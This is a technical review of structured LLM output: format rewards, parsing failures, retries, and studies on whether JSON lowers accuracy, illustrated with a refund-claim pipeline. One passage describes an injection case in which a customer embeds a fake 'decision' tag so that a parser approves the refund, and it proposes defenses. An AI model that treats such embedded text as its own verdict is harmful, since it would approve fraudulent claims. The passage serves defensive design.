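| Correct, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Wrong, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A wrong answer with tags gets the same reward as a correct one without them. The format reward also does not depend on the text between the tags. DeepSeek did this deliberately to see how the model's reasoning would develop without guidance on content. The resulting text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

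Training can also teach a model to follow schemas in general. Lu and colleagues used a detailed schema checker to reward models during training, which improved their JSON accuracy by up to 16%. A trained model can still produce invalid output.

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, which divides the output into messages. Each message has a header that assigns it to one of three channels. The analysis channel holds the model's reasoning, the commentary channel holds most tool calls, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. OpenAI advises against showing users the analysis channel because it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer.

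Harmony marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. A "decision" tag, by contrast, is ordinary text that a customer could type into a refund claim. If the software encodes the customer's message as ordinary text, nothing in it can become one of Harmony's special tokens.

With this format, the surrounding software should drop old analysis messages from the conversation after a final answer, but it must pass them back while the model is still making tool calls. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that wrongly formatted prompts will at least make the model worse at calling tools. The channels also don't control the layout inside the final answer. A developer who wants a separate fraud section in that answer must still ask for it in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding.

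### Four visible breakdowns

When a model does not keep to the refund format, the failure usually takes one of these forms:

| Breakdown | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing section | The output has no fraud analysis. | The parser finds no such field. |
| Value outside the permitted list | The decision is "reject". | The output parses, but a check against the schema fails. |
| Output cut off by the token limit | The text stops in the middle of the open questions. | A closing tag or brace is missing, and the service reports that the output reached the limit. |
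| Tag name inside the content | The evidence analysis quotes a customer who typed a "decision" tag. | There may be no error, and the parser may return the customer's words as the decision. |

*Pramana* (Sathish, 2026) gives a small but detailed record of the first two. Sathish trained models to solve logic puzzles in six sections taken from Navya-Nyaya, an Indian school of logic. The sections include an analysis of what is in doubt, a check for fallacies and a conclusion. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, learned from 55 worked examples. Sathish calls this Stage 1, and it followed a Stage 0 with a smaller model.

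Six of the ten Stage 1 test outputs failed to parse. Two lacked the fallacy check section and one lacked the conclusion. Sathish classes the other three as invalid values. In two of these, the model made up a type of doubt not on the permitted list, such as "vipratipatti_samshaya" where the list had "vipratipatti". The third lacked a required justification. None of the outputs had broken markup or sections in the wrong order, so the model had learned the format's layout better than its rules. The smaller model also passed only four of ten.

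Constrained decoding would have prevented all six failures if the grammar had covered the required fields as well as the headings. It is less clear whether the failures affected the answers. All ten Stage 1 answers are correct in one of Sathish's tables, but only four are correct in another, and those four come from the same kinds of puzzle as the outputs that parsed.

A token limit can also cut off an output before the format is complete. In *Pramana*, complete Stage 1 outputs averaged about 3,250 tokens. When Sathish compared the trained models with the originals under a 256-token limit, none of the outputs passed the format check, and he attributes the trained models' failures to the limit. The refund format is much shorter, but on many reasoning models the hidden thinking counts toward the same limit, so a difficult claim could use up the tokens before the model reaches the decision.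 If tagged text is cut off, the completed sections are still readable, but a JSON object without its closing brace is invalid as a whole.

Constrained decoding cannot prevent this, because it controls which tokens the model writes, not whether there is room for them all. An anonymous web page, *structured generation hidden complexity thresholds*, says that Anthropic's guarantee does not hold when an output reaches the limit or when the model refuses the request. Software should therefore check why the model stopped before reading the output.

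Of the four breakdowns, tag names inside the content are the most dangerous because the output may look fine. Suppose a customer's message includes a complete "decision" section with the word "approve", and the model quotes it in the evidence analysis before denying the claim. A parser that takes the first match will approve the refund. The shop can guard against this by replacing angle brackets in customers' messages before passing them to the model and rejecting any output in which a tag appears more than once.

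JSON has a similar weakness. An unescaped quotation mark normally makes the object invalid, so the parser reports an error. Under constrained decoding, the same mark can end the string early, and the grammar then forces the model to move on to the next field. The output is valid but is missing the rest of the sentence.

### Retry and repair

When an output fails a check, the software can retry by sending the original request again. If 40% of outputs were valid, as in *Pramana*, and each attempt were independent, three attempts would produce at least one valid output 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Retrying until an output passes is called rejection sampling. Park and colleagues point out that it exactly reproduces the model's own distribution over valid outputs, which masking does not. In the "reject" example, it would take about 2.2 attempts per claim on average and would yield the 65%, 22%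 and 13% in the table. It is impractical when valid outputs are rare, and useless against a fault that occurs on every attempt, such as a token limit that is too low.

Repair keeps the faulty output and corrects it. Ordinary code can add a missing brace or change "reject" to "deny". For less mechanical errors, the software can send the output back to the model with the error message and ask for a corrected version. The model may also change other fields, so the software should keep the original and check whether the decision has changed.

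Repair works poorly when an analysis is missing, because a fraud analysis added after "approve" cannot have influenced that decision. A full retry lets the model write the analysis before it decides. After two or three failed repairs or retries, the refund shop should send the claim to a member of staff.

Recent models rarely need this help with a short schema. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) had three models judge whether 250 automated warnings about research software pointed to real security concerns. Each model worked in two modes, answering in a single pass or exploring the code with tools first, for 1,500 runs in total. The output was a JSON object with a label, the reasoning behind it and several other fields.

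| Model | Outputs repaired | Permanent failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 2 in a single pass, 1 with tools |

All eight repairs were in single-pass runs. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice in single-pass runs, each time returning an empty response on all three attempts. In its third failure, it used all 12 permitted steps exploring the code and never gave a label.

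Claude Sonnet 5, the model with the permanent failures, was also the most accurate. With tools, it chose correctly among three labels in 92.4% of cases. GLM-5.2 eventually produced a valid output every time but was right in only 56%. A schema check could not have caught its errors, because the wrong labels were also permitted values. In some cases, GLM-5.2 concluded in its reasoning that a warning had no meaningful security relevance but still chose the label for recommending a security improvement.

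## The dispute over whether fixed formats lower accuracy

Researchers and developers have argued since 2024 about whether fixed formats lower accuracy. The loss is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with the structured format on the same questions. The models in the early studies are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of the loss on a current model. The dispute is still useful because it exposed several ways to measure the loss wrongly.

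### Large losses on reasoning tasks

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared four ways of getting an answer from a model:

- Free text. The model reasons and answers in ordinary prose.
- Two-pass generation. The model answers in prose, and a second call converts the answer to the required format.
- Format instructions. The prompt asks for JSON, XML or YAML (a notation based on indentation) with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.
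- JSON mode. A setting on the service makes the model return valid JSON.

The tests used the GSM8K math problems and two other reasoning tasks. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names. In Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. Each task had nine prompts, which combined three versions of the task description with three of the format description. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the nine prompts, for free text and for JSON requested in the prompt.

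| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, JSON | Last Letter, text | Last Letter, JSON | Shuffled Objects, text | Shuffled Objects, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 58.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 36.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 49.4 | 50.5 |

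JSON lowered the score in 10 of the 15 comparisons, by more than 10 points in seven of them. But Gemini gained 12 points on Last Letter, and Claude gained 13 on Shuffled Objects. Two-pass generation scored almost the same as free text on most models.

Some of the losses came from broken JSON. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude's JSON outputs failed to parse, which could account for most of its 63-point loss. GPT-3.5 lost 27 points on the same task even though nearly all its outputs parsed, so other factors must also have lowered accuracy. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt's exact wording. Claude's GSM8K scores with JSON had a standard deviation of 23 points across the nine prompts. When the researchers asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 74.7%, close to their results in free text.

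Classification tasks gave different results. On DDXPlus, where the model picks one of 49 diseases for a patient, all five models did better with JSON. Gemini scored 42% in free text, 60% with JSON instructions and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggested that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers. But on a task that sorts passages by type of stereotype, Llama's score fell from 65% to 39% with JSON instructions. A refund decision resembles both kinds of task, since the model has to reason about policy and evidence and then choose one of three words.

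### Answers written before the reasoning

The largest drops in accuracy came from JSON mode. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 scored 1.8% in JSON mode and 57% in free text, while Gemini scored 0.7% and 65%. Tam and colleagues found that all of GPT-3.5's JSON outputs put the answer field before the reasoning field. Its lower score therefore reflects the loss of reasoning before the answer as well as any effect of the format itself.

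In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024), the developer Dylan Castillo gave GPT-4o reasoning questions from the benchmark LiveBench and changed only whether the JSON field for the reasoning or the one for the answer came first. Over three runs, the model got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The question set was small, so both figures have wide margins of error, but the difference was statistically significant when he compared the two orders question by question.

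Castillo also found out why Gemini answered first. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (2024), he reports that Google's Python software kit sorted a schema's fields alphabetically before the model saw them, which he confirmed with 100 randomly generated schemas. This put "answer" before "reasoning" even when a developer had written them in the opposite order. Castillo renamed the answer field "solution". With the schema enforced, Gemini then scored 93.0% on GSM8K and 81.3% on Last Letter, where Tam and colleagues had recorded 47.8% and 0.7%. He had also improved the prompts, so the new name doesn't account for all of the gain, but free-text accuracy on Last Letter rose much less, from 65% to 83%.

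An output with this fault is still valid JSON, so the fault is easy to miss. In the revised refund schema, alphabetical sorting would move "decision" to second place, after the claim type and ahead of everything about the photograph, the policy and the customer's history. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. On any service, a developer can check the order by reading the raw text of a few outputs. The parsed object is less reliable because software may rearrange its fields.

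### A software vendor's reply

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt argued that Tam and colleagues had compared prompts of very different quality. Kurt works for dottxt (.txt), which makes structured-generation software and so had a commercial interest in the question. Tam and colleagues' free-text prompt for Last Letter specified the layout of the answer. Their JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not identify the tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

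His other main objection was to how Tam and colleagues read the answers. To avoid marking a correct answer wrong because of its layout, they had Claude 3 Haiku extract the final answer from each output, and they called this a "perfect text parser". They had checked a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, against human readers on 300 outputs and found 97.7% agreement. They chose Haiku because it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo more often than the other inexpensive models did.

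Kurt compared different ways of extracting answers from one recorded set of Llama's free-text outputs on Last Letter. A strict text pattern found the correct answer in 35% of cases, Haiku in 57%, and a handful of looser patterns in 61%. The strict pattern missed answers such as "AAA R" and "e-S-S-E", which a human reader would accept.

An appendix by Tam and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's free text scored 75.5% when Haiku extracted the answers and 43.7% when a strict pattern was used, which is below the 49.3% it averaged with JSON. Free text did better in their study partly because a second model extracted the answers. An application that uses free text needs a similar extraction step, which its developer should take into account.

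Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that described the JSON fields and included a worked example in the same format. With constrained decoding, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. He concluded that structured generation clearly does not hurt performance.

The reruns do not support such a broad conclusion. At least on GSM8K and Last Letter, the "unstructured" runs used the same JSON prompt as the structured ones, but without constrained decoding. The comparison therefore shows how constrained decoding affects a model that is already trying to write JSON, but not whether the model would have done better in prose. The gains were also small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so four points amount to six questions.

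Tam and colleagues replied on the Hugging Face page for *Let Me Speak Freely?*, objecting to the free-text result Kurt had started from. Llama had scored 57% there, using a prompt with one worked example. With the same wording and no example, it had scored 78% in free text, one point above Kurt's best JSON result. Averaged over all nine prompts, it scored 70% without the example and 45% with it. Kurt had himself noticed that the example was poor, because it used two names while every question had four. A weak free-text prompt can therefore distort a comparison as easily as a weak JSON prompt can.

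Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, later ran Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with four constrained-decoding tools. None of the tools scored below the unconstrained model on any of the three tasks, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. Guidance, which scored best, belongs to the project that hosts the benchmark's code. Geng and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of how a constraint could cause an error. A model about to write "89,000" in a digits-only field cannot write the comma and might continue with "890000". Their scores suggest that such errors were rare or that the benefits of constraints outweighed them.

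### A replication with mixed results

In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), Castillo repeated Kurt's tests and extended them to GPT-4o-mini. He first removed the overlap between the two conditions. In the unstructured prompt for GSM8K, he asked for reasoning in plain text followed by a line beginning "ANSWER", and in the structured prompt he asked for the same content in JSON. He also clarified the task descriptions and gave three worked examples.

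Kurt's result held on Llama 3 8B, where constrained JSON scored half a point below plain text on GSM8K, four points above on Last Letter and one point above on Shuffled Objects. The results for GPT-4o-mini were different. The table shows its percentage of correct answers with and without worked examples. The last column shows its results when the service enforced the schema through constrained decoding.

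| Task | Worked examples | Free text | Function calling | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 94.3 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | three | 93.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Last Letter | none | 87.3 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Last Letter | three | 92.0 | 94.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | none | 95.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | three | 92.7 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 65.9 |

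On GSM8K and Last Letter, the differences are small and neither format is consistently better. On Shuffled Objects, free text scored 5 to 30 points higher, and further work on the prompts did not close the gap. Adding worked examples made it much wider. With an enforced schema, the examples lowered the score by 24 points, even though they showed the model exactly what to write. Castillo offers no explanation for this. He allowed up to three retries when an output failed to parse, mostly for function calling, which if anything favored the structured formats.

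Tam and colleagues had tested the same model in a revision of their paper, and comparing their results with Castillo's shows how much depends on the prompt. On Shuffled Objects, their model scored 82.9% with free text and 81.8% with an enforced schema, a gap of about one point. Castillo's better prompt raised the scores to 95.1% and 89.8%, but widened the gap to about five points.

After Castillo fixed the order of the fields, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.2% on Shuffled Objects in free text, 92.3% when the prompt contained the schema and 86.2% when the service enforced it. With three worked examples, however, it scored highest with the schema in the prompt, at 98.4%, and scored 85.0% with enforcement. Castillo concluded that whether structured output lowers Gemini's accuracy depends on whether the term includes JSON requested in the prompt or only constrained decoding.

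### No causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

The largest study in the dispute covers more tasks and applies statistical tests to the differences. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, using prompts that described the reasoning and the answer in the same words and differed only in layout. The paper appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

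The eight tasks included the three from the earlier studies, a harder version of Last Letter, two tests of reasoning about bank loans, questions on running computer networks, and a test of whether a piece of code compiles. The researchers also varied the instructions to see whether the format, the instructions, both or neither affected the answers. On GSM8K, for instance, they told the model to solve the problem as a math teacher, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. For each task and format, they tested the difference from plain text under each set of instructions and combined the results into one p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the format had no effect.

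They report "no causal impact" of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of eight tasks and three formats, each counted twice, once with a p-value below 0.05 as the threshold for an effect and once with 0.1. The five scenarios with an effect come from only three combinations, shown in the first three rows of this table.

| Model, task and format | Plain text | Structured format | p-value |
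|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Last Letter, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, Shuffled Objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o, code compilation, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 0.051 |
| GPT-4o, computer networks, JSON | 25.0% | 33.0% | 0.179 |
| GPT-4.1, Shuffled Objects, JSON | 98.5% | 85.9% | below 0.001 |

If formats had no effect, 24 tests would still produce an average of about 1.2 false positives at the 0.05 threshold and 2.4 at 0.1. Yuan and colleagues found two significant effects at 0.05 and three at 0.1. The few effects on GPT-4o, one of them an improvement, are therefore close to what chance would produce.

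Yet the other 21 combinations do not show that the format made no difference. In the fourth row of the table, for example, JSON raised the score on the network questions by eight points, which would matter to anyone building such a system. But there were only 40 questions, so the gain was about three more correct answers on average, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also scored above 94% in plain text on GSM8K and Shuffled Objects, with only 200 questions in each, so a loss of a point or two would probably have gone unnoticed. To support a claim of no effect, the study would have to show that any loss is smaller than a set margin, such as two points, and it does not.

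It also found clear losses on other models. GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, lost 13 points on Shuffled Objects with JSON, far too much to attribute to chance. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84% to 60% on GSM8K with JSON, even counting only the questions on which its structured outputs were valid. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, however, got every Shuffled Objects question right in all three structured formats.

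JSON lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 3 points when the researchers excluded questions with invalid outputs, and by 17 points when they marked those outputs wrong. The smaller figure omits the questions on which the format did the most damage, while the larger one combines wrong answers with formatting errors that a retry might fix.

The study also casts some doubt on Kurt's six-question lead on Last Letter. Yuan and colleagues found wrong labels in five of the task's 150 questions. Each label had four letters, but the correct answer has five because a name such as "Juan Pablo" contains two words. Kurt's schema permitted only four-letter answers, so it could have pushed the model toward the wrong labels.

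### What the studies were comparing

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are lined up, because the studies were not measuring the same thing.

| Comparison | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Free text against JSON requested in the prompt | the effect of asking for the format | Tam and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues |
| Requested JSON against requested and enforced JSON | the effect of constrained decoding | Kurt, Geng and colleagues |
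| Free text against requested and enforced JSON | both effects together | Castillo |

Asking Llama for JSON could lower its accuracy by 20 points, and enforcing the format could then raise it by four, so both sides of the dispute would have correct data. The refund shop needs to compare a free-form answer with the format it would actually run, because those are the options it is choosing between.

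Mistakes on both sides of the dispute also support some rules for comparing free-text and structured formats. The prompts for both should give the same information and equally good examples, and the developer should put as much work into one as the other. The reasoning has to come before the answer in the raw output. The method for extracting answers should be equally lenient with both formats, and the developer should report what happened to outputs that failed to parse. Each format should be tested with more than one prompt, because a change of wording can move a score by more than the format does.

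None of the studies explained why Shuffled Objects was so vulnerable to structured formats. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 all lost accuracy on it in some structured format while doing about as well as before on most other tasks. Llama 3 8B did not lose accuracy on it in Castillo's test. The task requires the model to keep track of many small changes, which may be harder inside a JSON string, but nobody tested that. It is also unclear whether accuracy falls because the model is asked for a format or because the format is enforced. Lee and colleagues (2026) attributed the loss mainly to the request, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy more on the three models it tested.

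All the main experiments in the dispute used a format with one reasoning field and one answer field. Tam and colleagues chose this format to isolate the effect of the notation, and left more complex structures to later work. The model could write freely in the reasoning field. The refund schema allows only short entries on set topics, with no space for general reasoning, so even if these experiments showed no loss of accuracy, that result would not carry over to it.

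## Where the lost accuracy goes and how to recover it

When a structured format lowers accuracy, the remedy depends on the cause. Better decoding software can't help if the model does worse as soon as the prompt asks for JSON, and rewording the prompt won't help if the output keeps running into a token limit. Researchers who tried to separate these causes disagree about which matters most, but nearly all their remedies let the model finish reasoning before it has to follow the format.

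### Asking for the format or enforcing it

Lee and colleagues, who call this loss of accuracy the "format tax", ran the broadest test of it. Ten models answered in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown (plain text with symbols for headings) and LaTeX (a typesetting language common in mathematics). Each format had a reasoning section followed by an answer. The questions were 500 competition problems from MATH, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic.

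They ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, relative to free-form output, with hidden thinking off.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
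| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have published weights, and all six lost accuracy. With the fullest prompt, which included the grammar and two worked examples, requesting the format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it.

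Enforcing the output format raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but did not raise accuracy, which was 57.3% without enforcement and 55.7% with it. Free text scored 61.5%. Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even when the output around it was invalid, so broken syntax can't explain why structured output scored lower than free text.

Their explanation is that the format changes how much the model writes. In 71% of cases, the structured output was shorter than the free-form output for the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. About a quarter of correct free-form answers became incorrect in a structured format. That share exceeded 40% where the length changed most, in either direction. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because each model answered once per condition with random sampling, and two free-form runs would also have disagreed on some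 questions.

Scoring affected the result too. Lee and colleagues first used ordinary software to check the MATH answers, but it often missed correct answers surrounded by markup. When they switched to a model judge, the average loss on MATH fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Asking for LaTeX also lowered five models' quality scores by 5 to 16 points on writing tasks, where there is no answer to extract. The scores barely changed when the markup was removed and the text scored again to check whether the judge was simply penalizing the markup.

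The three newer closed models, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost almost no accuracy without an enforced grammar, and often gained some. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the vendors trained these models for structured output or whether the robustness came from general training. Three models are too few to support a claim about closed models as a group.

### When structure helped, and when enforcement backfired

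Most of the gains had specific causes. SmolLM3 scored below chance on the science questions in free text, so its accuracy could not fall much, and a format that restricted it to valid choices helped. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles in free text. The structured formats prevented this by requiring text in the reasoning section. Without those guesses, three of its four gains on the puzzles disappeared. Nemotron tended to begin its free-form answers with a table, which it filled in before it had worked through the clues. JSON had no place for the table, so the model reasoned step by step and did better.

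GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did seem to reason better in a structured format. On the logic puzzles, requesting JSON raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 13.5 points. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 cases in which only the structured answer was correct, and most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors. On math, Grok also gained in all four requested formats, by 1.4 to 5.6 points, while GPT-5.4-nano lost slightly. Neither model gained consistently on science.

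Enforcement had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-nano. On MATH, it scored 88.9% in free text and slightly less when asked for XML, but only 29.5% when a grammar enforced the XML. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer section with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." These placeholders would all pass a schema check. Enforcing LaTeX lowered its score by 29 points, while enforcing JSON didn't lower it. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

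### A long schema and a short token limit

The formats in these tests had only two sections. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a much longer schema, with nested fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and the final answer. The instructions were 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the free-form prompt. A longer prompt might lower accuracy by itself, so Fan added a detailed control prompt that asked for the same analyses in ordinary prose. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on 100 of the hardest MATH problems.

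| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On the easy GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, so a format lowers accuracy only when the task already takes up most of that capacity.

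Most of Haiku's loss, though, has a simpler cause, Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per output. Of Haiku's 100 JSON outputs, 49 reached the limit, and 45 of those were wrong. Fan then raised the limit.

| Haiku's format | Token limit | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

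When the limit was large enough for Haiku to finish its answers, it scored higher in JSON than it had in detailed prose under the smaller limit. The 28-point gap between prose and JSON in the first table is therefore poor evidence that JSON interferes with Haiku's reasoning. The smaller limit hurt Haiku because its answers are long. On problems that both Claude models solved in free text, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

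GPT-4o-mini's 28-point loss needs another explanation, because none of its JSON outputs reached the limit and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Competition for capacity is a reasonable guess, but Fan inferred it from the scores rather than observing it inside the model.

Fan next varied the length of the schema. The shortest had only an answer field, the second added one field for reasoning, and the third had a list of steps.

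| Model | Free-form | Answer only (73 characters) | One reasoning field (117) | List of steps (177) | Full schema (1,774) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A single reasoning field barely reduced accuracy on any model, but the full schema reduced it substantially on three of the four. Length, number of fields and nesting all increased together, so we can't tell from this test which of them caused the drop. For Haiku, the last column also includes the effect of the token limit.

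The table's 93% for Sonnet with the full schema is doubtful. When Fan later reran that test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, although its scores in free text and with the one-field and steps schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, which nobody outside Anthropic can check, and kept the original number. If the reruns are more accurate, long schemas can lower Sonnet's accuracy too, which would weaken Fan's main claim about strong models.

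Many results on other tasks come from single runs and deserve less weight. In one, GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on Shuffled Objects, the swap-tracking task from the earlier dispute. In another, Haiku lost 13 points on physics questions but gained 15 on law questions, where going through the options one by one seems to have helped. Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is a reason for caution about the closed models that lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests.

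Forced tool calls lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard MATH problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode without a schema, 34% with the full schema in the prompt and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool. The model could not write text before the forced call, so any reasoning had to fit into the arguments, and the typical output shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When Fan made the tool optional, GPT-4o-mini used it in only 8 of 100 outputs and scored 57%. Haiku, which can write text before a tool call, scored 88%. Developers who force a model without hidden thinking to call a tool such as "record_decision" should therefore put a reasoning field first in the arguments or let the model write text before the call.

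### Two studies that blame the decoder

Luv Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* also separates requesting structure from enforcing it, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The test used 200 GSM8K problems and five random seeds, with no hidden thinking.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
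| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models. Enforcing it cost Llama 25.3 points.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on the 500 MATH problems, using a schema with a list of steps and an answer.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
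| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

The request cost at most 5 points, and enforcement took off a further 9 to 28.

Reddy and colleagues trace the lost accuracy to steps where the model gives the permitted tokens little probability. If their combined probability is α, masking shifts the model's distribution by log(1/α), and these shifts add up over the output. In the scratched grinder example, the permitted decisions had a combined probability of 0.5, so the shift was log 2, or about 0.7. A model that is about to begin with "Ok" might give an opening brace a probability of 0.01, for a shift of about 4.6. A small total guarantees that accuracy changes little, but accuracy can also hold up when the total is large, since forcing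 a brace may do no harm to the reasoning that follows.

### What could reconcile the results

Two of the studies tested Haiku 4.5. It gained about a point on MATH when Lee and colleagues asked for a two-field JSON object and allowed 8,192 tokens. It lost 36 points when Fan used the long schema and allowed 2,048 tokens, but scored slightly higher with Fan's one-field schema than in free text. Across both studies, JSON lowered this model's accuracy only when the schema was long and the token limit was tight.

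Llama's 25-point loss also depends on the test setup. Reddy and colleagues measured 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with an enforced schema, compared with 55.2% in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Geng and colleagues had found no loss from enforcement on the same model and task. The prompt, the schema or the version of the decoding software must account for much of the difference, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

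Some individual effects are also much larger than the averages. Enforcement lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models Lee and colleagues tested by only 1.6 points overall. But on MATH, SmolLM3 lost 12 points when they requested JSON and 23 when they enforced it, and GPT-5.4-nano produced its placeholders only under enforcement.

Task difficulty may explain why requesting JSON helped Qwen3-8B on GSM8K in one study but lowered its MATH score by 9 points in another. Scoring software often missed correct MATH answers inside markup, so part of the enforcement loss that Reddy and colleagues report could come from scoring errors.

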